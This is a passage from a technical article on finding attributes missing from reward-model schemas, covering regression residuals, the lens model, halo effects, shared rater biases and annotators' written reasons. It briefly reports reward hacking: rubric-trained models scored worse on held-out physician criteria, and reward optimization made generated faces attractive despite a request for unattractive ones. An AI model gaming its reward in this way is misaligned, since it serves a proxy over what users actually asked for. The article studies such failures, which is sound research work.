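Given enough data, regression converges to these weights because e is uncorrelated with the listed attributes. Each fitted weight is the true weight βᵢ plus γδᵢ, where γ is the omitted attribute's weight and δᵢ is the slope linking it to listed attribute i. In the medical case, the fitted weight on completeness is 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.1. The noise-free residual is γe. Since e has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, the residual has a variance of 0.4² × 0.75 = 0.12. The residual's correlation with relevance is the square root of 0.75, or 0.87.

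Refitting the weights therefore hides part of the omission. If the developer had kept the true weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the noise-free residual would have been 0.4R, with a variance of 0.16. Refitting can hide more of the omission when the omitted attribute is more strongly correlated with a listed one. The next table varies only the correlation between completeness and relevance in the medical example.

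| Correlation of K and R | Fitted weight on K | Variance explained | Noise ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 68% | 84% | 16 points |
| 0 | 0.30 | 55% | 81% | 26 points |
| −0.5 | 0.10 | 52% | 76% | 24 points |
| −0.9 | −0.06 | 63% | 70% | 8 points |

In the last row, the schema comes within 8 points of the ceiling, although relevance matters to readers as much as before. So a small gap is weak evidence that a schema is complete. The omitted attribute may just be correlated with a listed one in this sample, and training can break that correlation. The fitted weight on completeness has also turned negative, so a model trained on these weights would learn to leave things out, even though readers value completeness.

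When a model fitted to people's overall choices gives an attribute an implausible weight, another attribute may be missing. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti et al., 2025) used scores on 12 attributes to predict people's choices between chatbots' step-by-step explanations. It fitted a model made of many decision trees and used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the attributes behind it. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. On one of the two datasets, however, consistency with the information in the question counted against an explanation. This happened with the researchers' own attribute scores and with those from one of their three language models. People are unlikely to dislike consistency, so an omitted attribute could explain the result, but so could overlap among the 12 attributes, or chance, since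 that dataset had only 80 questions.

Such rankings are a common way to study preferences, and the formula shows what they can miss. They divide up only the part of the judgments that the listed attributes predict, so they don't measure how much is left over. They can also misstate the importance of the listed attributes. In the medical example, a ranking based on fitted weights would make completeness look one-fifth as important as correctness, when the true figure is three-fifths.

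### Testing a candidate on pairwise choices

Choices between two responses leave no ratings to regress, so the developer compares two logistic regressions instead. In the first, only the difference between the schema's scores, S, affects the odds that a person prefers response A to response B:

log-odds = a(S_A − S_B)

The second adds the difference in the candidate attribute, F:

log-odds = a(S_A − S_B) + g(F_A − F_B)

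The first equation is the Bradley-Terry model with S as the reward and a multiplier, a, that reflects how consistently people choose the higher-scoring response. To compare the two, the developer computes each model's log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made. A likelihood-ratio test then uses the statistic

2 × (log-likelihood with F − log-likelihood without F)

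If the candidate adds nothing, this exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

The matched-pair test, once there is a candidate attribute, is a special case of this comparison. Take 200 pairs of medical answers with equal correctness and completeness, and suppose readers choose the more relevant answer in 150 of them, which is the 75% rate the medical example predicts with one reader per pair. Because the schema scores the two answers in each pair equally, the first regression can only give each answer a 50% chance, and its log-likelihood is −138.6. If F marks which answer is more relevant, the second regression sets g to 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. This gives the more relevant answer a 75% chance and raises the log-likelihood to −112.5. The statistic is 52.3, far above 3.84.

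Matched pairs also make an omission easier to see. In the medical example, the fitted schema would identify the preferred answer in 76% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 84% for a model that included relevance. On matched pairs, the figures are 50% and 75%. Most random pairs differ enough in correctness that relevance seldom decides the choice, so accuracy on random pairs can be fairly high even when the schema is missing an attribute.

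A candidate can pass the test even if people don't care about it. If S gives completeness too little weight, any feature that correlates with completeness, such as length, will improve the predictions. The developer can reduce this risk by entering the difference on each listed attribute separately, which lets the regression correct the weights and attribute only the remaining improvement to the candidate.

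The size of g also matters. If people chose the answer with some feature in just 51% of 20,000 matched pairs, the statistic would be 8.0, and the feature would pass the test even though it barely affected anyone's choice. The test also assumes that the choices are independent. If a few annotators each judged thousands of pairs, a personal quirk would look like a general preference.

### The lens model

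Psychologists studied residuals of this kind long before reward models existed. In Egon Brunswik's 1952 lens model, a person cannot observe the thing being judged, called the criterion, and has to infer it from visible cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes pathologists who rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from patients' biopsy slides. The cues were nine features of the slides, and the criterion was how many months the patient survived. Across 193 slides, the correlation between the ratings and survival was practically zero.

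A lens model study runs two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the person's judgments and one to predict the criterion. In 1964 Hursch, Hammond and Hursch worked out how to relate the two, and Tucker proposed an alternative formulation that same year. The result is known as the lens model equation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it in this form, except that they write C for what appears here as C′, to avoid confusion with correctness:

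rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C′ × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- rₐ is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and its prediction from the cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and their prediction from the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two predictions.
- C′ is the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

The equation follows from splitting the judgments and the criterion each into a prediction and a residual. Regression makes each residual uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both predictions. The judgments and the criterion can therefore be related only through their predictions or through their residuals. If both variables have a variance of 1, the predictions have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). One term is the correlation between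 the predictions multiplied by their standard deviations, and the other is the same product for the residuals.

If the cues include everything that matters and act linearly, C′ should be about zero. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C′ may differ from zero when researchers have left out a variable or when the cues have nonlinear effects.

The equation applies to attribute schemas if a second reader's verdicts take the place of the criterion. In the medical example, correctness and completeness are the cues. Both readers use them in the same way, so G is 1, and both regressions explain 52% of the variance, so Rₑ² and Rₛ² are both 0.52. Each reader's residuals have a variance of 0.24, of which 0.12 comes from relevance and is common to both. C′ is therefore 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5, and

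rₐ = 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.76

This is the same noise ceiling, split into the part the schema accounts for and the part it misses. Adding relevance to the cues would leave only noise in the residuals, so C′ would fall to zero.

### What decades of lens model studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 data cover 259 task environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. In these data, C′ had a mean of 0.05 and a median of zero, but it varied with the kind of task and judge. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

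| Task environments | Mean C′ |
|---|---|
| All | 0.05 |
| Experimenters gave judges the cue values | 0.03 |
| Judges had to work out the cue values themselves | 0.13 |
| Judges were novices | 0.03 |
| Judges were experts | 0.17 |

The low average C′ is poor evidence that researchers' lists of cues were usually complete. Many papers did not report C′, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for those papers. They considered this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated their data, but when experimenters make up all the cues, there may be none to omit. People who read a chatbot's answer are more like the judges who had to find the cues themselves, and Karelaia and Hogarth think those judges relied on information missing from the researchers' models.

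Rater noise also pulls C′ toward zero. In the medical example, C′ would be 1 if readers made no random errors, and 0.8 if each set of verdicts were an average over four readers. Kaufmann and colleagues criticize earlier meta-analyses for not correcting for measurement error, but they left C′ out of their own analysis because earlier work had put its average at only 0.08.

One finding in this literature favors fixed schemas. A linear model of a judge tends to predict the criterion better than the judge does, because it applies the judge's weights without random errors. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average correlation with the criterion was 0.64 for such models and 0.55 for the judges, so dropping the residual usually removed more noise than knowledge. The models' advantage was smaller where C′ was larger, falling from 0.11 for models of novices to 0.01 for models of experts.

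This is a good reason not to treat every residual as a hidden value, but it applies only partly to preferences. A consideration that sways the judge without affecting survival is an error when the goal is to predict survival, so removing it helps. But the same consideration may be part of the answer when the goal is to learn what people want. Averaging over more readers removes noise but keeps whatever they have in common.

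Binary choices need a modified equation. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* applies a logistic version to nurses' yes-or-no judgments of whether a patient was at risk. This version keeps a term for the correlation between the two models' residuals and adds two more, each for the correlation between one model's predictions and the other's residuals.

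### A check with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the attributes that shape real preferences, so it is hard to know whether a gap comes from a missing attribute. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) faced this problem with about 5,000 generated images, each rated by nine people from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it. One reward model predicted the average rating directly from the image and its prompt. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the actions in the prompt, then combined these predictions in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted ratings of new images better than the attribute-based models.

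The attribute list may have left out something people cared about, but Collins and colleagues had other explanations too. An AI system scored the attributes, and its scores may not have matched how people saw the images. A weighted sum may also have been too simple, and the ratings were averages over three uses for an image, such as a phone background or a T-shirt.

So they built a second experiment in which they knew exactly what decided the preference. They replaced the human ratings with a small decision tree that checked whether an image was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic, and labeled it good or bad. They trained four kinds of reward model on these labels and measured how well each ranked good images above bad ones in a held-out set.

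| What the reward model learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| The good-or-bad labels only | Baseline |
| The three attributes in the rule | Better than the baseline |
| Those three and the other image attributes | Little further gain |
| Only attributes that were not in the rule | A "dramatic drop" |

The outcome matches what residual analysis would predict. Performance drops visibly when the attributes that decide the preference are left out and recovers when they are restored, while attributes that play no part in the rule add almost nothing. The test was easy, though, because Collins and colleagues removed all three deciding attributes at once, whereas a developer will more often have missed one out of many. The target was also free of rater noise, because the same AI system's scores determined both the attributes and the labels.

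Even with the right three attributes, the reward model fell short of a perfect score, which was possible in principle because the rule had no randomness. Collins and colleagues suspect the embeddings, the numerical summaries of the images that the model took as input. Because a model can fall short even when no attribute is missing, an improvement from adding a specific candidate attribute is better evidence of an omission than the shortfall itself.

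The weights changed as one would expect from the omitted-variable formula. When the three deciding attributes were missing, the reward model put its weight on attributes with related meanings, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling". A developer who looked only at the fitted weights would have concluded that the preference depended on how captivating an image was, even though the rule never used that attribute.

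## What else can cause a gap between attribute scores and holistic judgments?

A schema can fall short of the noise ceiling even when it lists every relevant attribute. The developer may have measured an attribute badly or combined the scores with the wrong rule, or readers may share a bias. Differences in taste can look like a missing attribute or hide one. Raters can also hide one by letting their overall impression influence every attribute score.

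### Badly measured attributes

Suppose all the medical answers are equally relevant, so their value depends only on correctness and completeness: H = 0.5C + 0.3K, with C and K independent. The list is now complete, but the completeness scores contain as much random error as real variation. Length correlates with true completeness at 0.7, and readers don't care about length for its own sake. If the developer adds length to the regression, it gets a weight of 0.14 because it carries information about completeness that the noisy scores lack, and it would pass a held-out test for a missing attribute.

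The developer can expose the mistake by measuring completeness better, for example by averaging the scores of several raters whose errors are independent.

| Raters per answer | Weight on completeness score | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| No measurement error | 0.30 | 0 |

If readers did care about length, its weight would level off above zero.

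Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In one simulated dataset of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the relationship, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33, because 60% of the variation in those ratings was noise. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales falsely appeared to add information about pool deaths.

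More data makes this worse, since a larger sample lets the test detect smaller spurious effects. The false-positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5% with 30,000 observations, underlying correlations of 0.2 and measures that were 80% reliable, a level psychologists usually find acceptable. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which can account for measurement error when estimating the weights.

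They also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, which would imply that improving a very poor measure can produce more of them. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) trace this pattern to an assumption that both measures are equally reliable. Without that assumption, a better measure of the listed attribute always shrinks the spurious association.

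### One attribute, three measures

A consistent score can also measure the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much this matters, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people living in 35 countries rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, and then each held several conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

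If stated priorities guide ratings, people who put factuality first should reward factual responses more than others do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this for seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity, and measured each attribute in three ways. The last column shows how much an attribute's weight rose on average with each standard deviation increase in its stated priority.

| Measure | How it works | Effect of stated priority |
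|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature computed from the response, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for "factual and informative" | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict people's perception of the attribute | 0.33 |
| Aggregate attribute profile | Other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

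The profiles are evidence that people reward what they say they care about. A researcher who used only the text proxies would conclude the opposite about the same people from the same ratings.

Most of the proxies were poor measures. The density of numbers and capitalized words barely tracked how factual participants thought a response was. Length did track it, although the survey never asked about length. A developer who used density to measure factuality might add length to the list of attributes, even though part of length's effect was perceived factuality.

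The profiles describe a model rather than a particular response, and they average many people's perceptions, so greater reliability may explain part of their advantage. Models that did well on one attribute also tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.92. But general quality cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate check the effect was 0.93 when the researchers paired each priority with its own profile and −0.06 when they paired it with a different attribute's profile. The difference between profiles and proxies was statistically clear, but the composites did not differ reliably from either. Chen, Zheng and Zhu added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it was exploratory.

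### The wrong combining rule

Suppose readers value completeness more when an answer is correct, so that H = 0.5C + 0.3K + 0.3CK. Both attributes are on the list, and the developer measures them perfectly. The best weighted sum still explains only 62% of the variance in one reader's judgments, against a noise ceiling of 78%.

The matched-pair test distinguishes a wrong combining rule from an omitted attribute. If only the rule is wrong, readers would agree just half the time on which of two answers with matching attribute scores is better, because any rule would rate those answers equally. The developer can also fit a more flexible model to the same attribute scores. If that closes the gap, the schema had the wrong rule.

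Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, offer such a model. It assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating, so it allows for thresholds and interactions. They tested it on Tripadvisor hotel reviews that rated six criteria, such as cleanliness and service, as well as the stay overall. In the 2019 data, the linear model had an average squared error of 0.245 and the flexible model 0.217. The lowest error any nondecreasing rule could have achieved on the test reviews was about 0.204.

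The linear form accounted for roughly a sixth of the linear model's error. Omitted attributes, differences between travelers and noise could all contribute to the rest. The learned rule also made sense. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two helped a lot, while raising it from four to five made almost no difference.

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove in *CARMO* that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is a possible true reward that correlates with no weighted sum of those criteria. The product CK in the medical example is such a reward, and it contains no new attribute, so the theorem doesn't show that every list leaves an attribute out.

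The rule for combining a rubric's verdicts can matter more in training than in evaluation. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from changing how verdicts are weighted or grouped when the criteria stay the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a large effect when a rubric serves as the training reward. The researchers trained a small language model on medical rubrics, then tested it on physician-written criteria held out of training.

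| Training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, with credit only when a whole group holds | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the checklist | 36.7 |

Changing only the rule recovered at least a third of the loss. The researchers use this result to dispute the explanation that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave for a similar decline, which was that the rubrics were incomplete. But most of the loss remained, and they acknowledge that no criterion penalized burying the key advice under unrequested material. A judge who gives one overall score may also consider unlisted qualities. The wrong rule and the missing criterion probably both contributed.

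A developer can also keep the weighted sum and add a gate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a response that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others.

### Readers with different tastes

Suppose again that only correctness and completeness matter. Half the readers give completeness a weight of 0.8, and the other half, who prefer short answers, give it −0.2, so the average is still 0.3. A schema with average weights explains 48% of the variance in individual judgments. The noise ceiling is 83% if the developer estimates it by asking the same readers twice, and the schema then seems to miss a great deal. Comparing different readers instead gives a ceiling of 48%, and the gap disappears. The schema needs separate weights for the two groups rather than another attribute.

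Averaging across readers can also hide an omission from the schema. If half the readers like humor and half dislike it equally, humor has no average effect, and two randomly chosen readers will agree on a matched pair only half the time. The developer could detect the omission by showing each reader the same pair on two occasions. Readers who consistently choose the funnier answer, or consistently avoid it, are responding to something outside the schema.

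Estimating separate weights takes many judgments per person. Participants in PRISM differed considerably in the weight they gave to length (mean 0.23, standard deviation 0.17), but most had only about six conversations. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights for the text features from each half, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average.

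A developer may also mistake an omission for a difference in taste. Kitch and Shah studied 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, an AI conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and then give an overall rating. They used all the reviews to learn a common rule for combining the three scores into an overall rating, and treated departures from it as bias in how reviewers combine criteria. Under a simplified model of acceptance, removing this bias would change nearly 16% of decisions. But a reviewer may depart from the rule because of a strength or flaw that none of the three scales covers, and correcting the rating would then remove the evidence that a scale was missing.

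### The halo effect

Psychologists have known since at least 1920 that a rater's overall impression influences their scores for specific qualities. This halo effect can hide something the schema leaves out, so residual analysis uses holistic judgments from people who did not rate the attributes.

In the original medical example, relevance matters but is not on the list. Suppose each rater adds their full overall impression of an answer to its correctness and completeness scores. A relevant answer then looks more correct and more complete than it is.

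| Who scored the attributes | Variance in one reader's judgments explained |
|---|---|
| Raters with no halo | 52% |
| A different reader, with halo | 63% |
| The same reader, with halo | 84% |
| Noise ceiling | 76% |

When the same person provides both the attribute scores and the holistic judgments, the schema appears to exceed the noise ceiling because that person's random error affects both. A result above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign of shared error. Using different people removes the shared error, but the gap is still smaller than it should be because their impressions also reflect relevance.

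A high correlation between attributes does not by itself show a halo effect, since good answers may be good in several ways. In HelpSteer2, for example, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. This may be because correct answers are more helpful, or because annotators who found an answer helpful rated its correctness too generously.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two by measuring how strongly a rater's sub-scores still correlated after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and rater strictness. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five skills, and the remaining correlation averaged 0.26. In a follow-up with six cheaper judges, scoring each skill in a separate request cut the median from 0.31 to 0.16. It remains unclear whether people show more halo than AI judges. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that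 AI judges might show more, but a later check with both groups scoring the same traits suggested the opposite.

This supports the practice in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where AI judges mainly assess one criterion at a time. Scoring criteria separately also avoids a related problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, in which an AI judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time.

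The attribute list can also influence the overall verdict. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues warn that listing some criteria gives judges license to ignore everything else. If annotators score the attributes just before choosing a response, they may give less thought to qualities that have no scale. The omission would then not show up in either the scores or the choices. A developer can check for this by randomly assigning some annotators to choose without seeing the list.

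### Biases that readers share

A bias that most readers share can pass all the statistical tests for a missing attribute. For example, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people are more likely to believe a statement when its wording is confident. If so, readers would agree on matched pairs, and adding confidence to the schema would improve predictions on new answers. To detect such a bias, the developer needs to change the conditions under which readers judge, such as by giving them the facts, more time or clearer instructions. If the preference for confident wording then fades, readers had probably mistaken confidence for correctness.

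Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, did this with faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four portraits and told them that all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by quality and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

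The researchers compared only the real photographs in each set to keep differences in image quality from explaining the result. Participants tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference. The same people ranked the faces and then rated their attractiveness, so a halo effect may have inflated the association.

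Reward models trained on human choices between images show a similar pattern. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how the models' scores changed. For four of the five models, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception, ImageReward, was trained on choices by annotators whose instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste.

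Length and formatting raise the same issue for text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared answers to the same prompt in PRISM. With the model and the other measured features held fixed, a response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation. Instructions may help here too. Wang and colleagues told HelpSteer2 annotators to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of the annotators' reasons mentioned style, although people can leave out influences they did not notice.

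### Should every predictive attribute get a weight?

A predictive attribute, such as attractiveness, helps forecast what people will choose. An endorsed attribute is one people would want to count after thinking about it. An attribute can be predictive without being endorsed, so evidence that the schema omits something does not settle whether the developer should reward it.

One position is that a schema should describe what people reward. A developer who discards a preference because it looks shallow replaces users' judgment with their own, and may be wrong about why users have it. In PRISM, 24% of participants asked for more length or detail at least once, compared with 7% who asked for less. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Treating the whole effect of length as a bias would ignore these requests. Kitch and Shah lean toward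 the descriptive view for moral decisions such as allocating kidneys, where they think closely matching human preferences may be critical.

The other position is that a schema should describe what people endorse on reflection. The participants who ranked faces were asked to judge image quality, to which attractiveness was irrelevant. Optimizing for their preferences can also work against a user's explicit request. Mannering and colleagues asked image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then optimized the output with a reward model. For one generator, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chatbot refusals raise a similar problem, since a user may rate a refusal poorly and still think, on reflection, that the chatbot was right to refuse.

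This second position is hard to apply because it requires finding out what people endorse. General surveys are a weak guide, since PRISM participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length. A more direct method would be to show people that a particular feature had influenced their choices and ask whether they wanted it to count, but they might give the answer that sounds most respectable, or disagree with one another.

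A developer can measure a feature without rewarding it. Mannering and colleagues propose that an image's score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. They estimated each face's attractiveness and adjusted the scores to depend less on it. For one combination of generator and reward model, this lowered the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. Leaving attractiveness off the list of attributes would not have done this, because correlated features such as youth could stand in for it.

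## What do people's stated reasons add to the list?

Residual analysis can show that a schema is missing something, but someone then has to read the answers with the largest residuals and guess what is missing. The people who made the choices may be able to name it. For example, a reader who writes "this one answered what I asked" comes close to defining relevance. Explanation mining means collecting such reasons and searching them for considerations the schema does not cover.

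### From written reasons to a new attribute

The work takes five steps.

1. Collect a written reason with every choice.
2. Code each reason, which means marking which of the schema's attributes it mentions.
3. Set aside the reasons that mention something outside the schema.
4. Group these reasons by topic and name each group.
5. Have new raters score options on each named quality, and check whether the scores improve predictions of held-out choices.

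People's reasons for choosing between two options tend to be more useful than their reasons for a rating. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who ranked two responses explained how the responses differed, for example that one was "a bit unnatural". Annotators who rated responses mostly explained why each was good, and sometimes wrote only that it had followed the instruction.

Language models can do the grouping and naming. *CritLens* (2026) presents a tool for making decisions from written reviews. A language model reads the passages that the current criteria do not cover, identifies three to six topics and proposes two or three new criteria. Users adopted about one or two of them per round. The model then sets each new criterion's weight by comparing it with its neighbors, whereas step 5 relies on people's choices.

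*Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a more elaborate system for sorting texts into named categories. One component checks the categories for overlaps, gaps and uneven breadth. The system can finish once the categories cover more than 85% of the texts in an audit and pass its other checks. That is enough to summarize a collection, but the categories could completely miss a consideration that appears in 2% of reasons, since all of those reasons could be among the texts left uncovered.

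Here is an invented example. A developer with a schema of correctness and completeness collects 1,000 choices between medical answers, each with a reason.

| What the reason contains | Number of reasons |
|---|---|
| Only correctness, completeness or both | 610 |
| A preference with no reason ("The first answer is better") | 150 |
| At least one point that neither attribute covers | 240 |

Of the 240 reasons the schema doesn't cover, 210 fall into three groups and 30 fit none of them. For each group, the developer takes 200 held-out pairs of answers that tie on correctness and completeness but differ in the quality that group describes. The last column gives the likelihood-ratio statistic for adding that quality to the schema.

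| Candidate | Reasons | Readers chose the answer with more of it | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the question | 110 | 150 of 200 | 52.3 |
| Explains what to do next | 60 | 124 of 200 | 11.6 |
| Has a kind tone | 40 | 104 of 200 | 0.3 |

With three candidates, the developer should raise the usual threshold of 3.84 to about 5.7 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. Relevance and next steps both pass the higher threshold. If relevant answers also tend to explain next steps, the developer should enter both qualities in one regression, since the apparent effect of one may be due to the other.

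Kindness fails the test, although 40 people gave it as a reason. The kind answers those people saw may also have been better in other ways. Kindness could still have a small effect, because 200 pairs are too few to detect a shift from 50% to 52%. How often people mention an attribute is a poor guide to how much it affects their choices. Relevance appears in only 11% of the reasons, but it strongly affects choices whenever the other attributes tie.

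### Reasons in public datasets

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One preferred a response for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", a quality that none of the five HelpSteer scales would isolate. In PRISM, the earlier dataset of rated conversations, participants gave open-ended feedback only at the end of a conversation. One complained that the chatbot had asked no questions, which suggests a possible attribute but isn't tied to a particular choice. Researchers can also compare the Community Alignment reasons with features found in the choices alone, which *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026)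 studies.

People can only give reasons that the options bring to mind. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but if no candidate reply mentions faith, their choices won't reveal this preference, and their stated reasons probably won't either.

The problem is common. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. Only 30% included one that put economic and physical security ahead of individual autonomy. Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. They used this method to build Community Alignment.

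### How much do the existing attributes cover?

NVIDIA's researchers have classified people's stated reasons using their own attribute schema. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected 24,698 usable reasons, averaging about four sentences each. They searched for keywords linked to each of the five HelpSteer attributes, such as "accurate" for correctness, and also had a language model classify the reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later reported new counts for the HelpSteer2 reasons using the same keywords.

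| Attribute | Keywords, 2024 | Language model, 2024 | Keywords, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% |

These counts vary so much that a developer cannot determine from any single coding what share of reasons the schema covers. Even the two keyword counts for coherence differ by a factor of 19.

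Wang and colleagues also looked for 24 factors from earlier research, including politeness, empathy and persuasiveness. They classed 11 of these as close to the HelpSteer attributes, and 90.1% of reasons mentioned at least one of the 11. Stylistic factors were rare, and agreement with the user's views or imitation of the user's style appeared in only 1.4% of reasons. The 24 factors are themselves a fixed list, so despite the apparently good coverage, a reason that matched none of them would not have shown up as a new category.

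Relevance shows how loose coding can hide an omission. The language model found it in 36.7% of the reasons. Wang and colleagues classified it under helpfulness, but their keyword list treats "relevant" and "irrelevant" as signs of coherence. Either way, a reason about relevance counts as covered, even though relevance has no scale of its own. A stricter version of step 2 would count a reason as covered only if a rater following a scale's written definition would have scored the two answers differently on that scale.

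Instructions also shape the reasons that people give. The HelpSteer2 annotators wrote their reasons after scoring the five attributes. Their guidelines ranked the considerations from instruction following down to clarity, with the shorter answer preferred in a tie. Their reasons very likely repeat these considerations.

The newer dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, offers some evidence of the effect. It has 40,476 comparisons, and annotators were instructed to give a reason of one or two sentences. Those who judged code had extra instructions to check for comments and good coding style. By the keyword count, 38.0% of their reasons mentioned verbosity, compared with 31.3% for general prompts, and 12.5% mentioned complexity, compared with 8.6%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the instructions probably caused the differences, although code differs from other text in many ways. A developer who wants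 to find out what a schema lacks should therefore collect some reasons from people who have never seen it.

Researchers can also keep the considerations separate instead of sorting them into five attributes. *RLBFF* (2025) converts the written feedback in a related HelpSteer3 dataset into specific principles, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a supporting passage from the feedback. A reward model then learns to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle. These principles preserve considerations that a short schema would merge or drop, but only those that an annotator wrote down.

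The same data can also be used to train a reward model to write reasons, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues' model scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained to write a justification with its verdict, and 90.0 when trained to give only the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from rewarding a model for making the same core points as the human annotators. The paper also reports that AI judges often picked the right response but gave a flawed critique. This happened 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from 2025. An AI judge can therefore agree with people's choices while missing their reasons.

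### Asking which features mattered

In an earlier study, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues asked people which of two options they preferred, which was better on each feature, and which features had mattered. They treated any feature a person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice.

Assuming that unmentioned features didn't affect a reader's choice makes it possible to create more examples from it. Suppose a reader prefers a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one and mentions only correctness. The method assumes length didn't matter, so it swaps the lengths and adds a second example in which a long, correct answer beats a short, wrong one. Each additional unmentioned feature allows more swaps.

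Peng and colleagues tested the method on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as color, smell and weight. With simulated users, it needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate preferences than learning from choices alone, especially when only one or three of the features mattered. It kept this advantage with 36 human participants, who were split into three groups of 12 and answered 30 questions each. People who named the important features reported no more frustration than people who only made choices, and they did not take significantly longer.

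The experiment could not test whether people know their own reasons, because Peng and colleagues trained the participants to apply a scoring rule that told them exactly which features counted. Participants also could not reveal a missing feature, because every feature was already on the list. Peng and colleagues add that swapping features is harder in text, where a developer cannot simply exchange the toxicity of two responses.

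### Reasons from a language model

Many datasets contain choices but no reasons. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model supplies them. The method starts from an embedding of each option, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its text, and has five stages:

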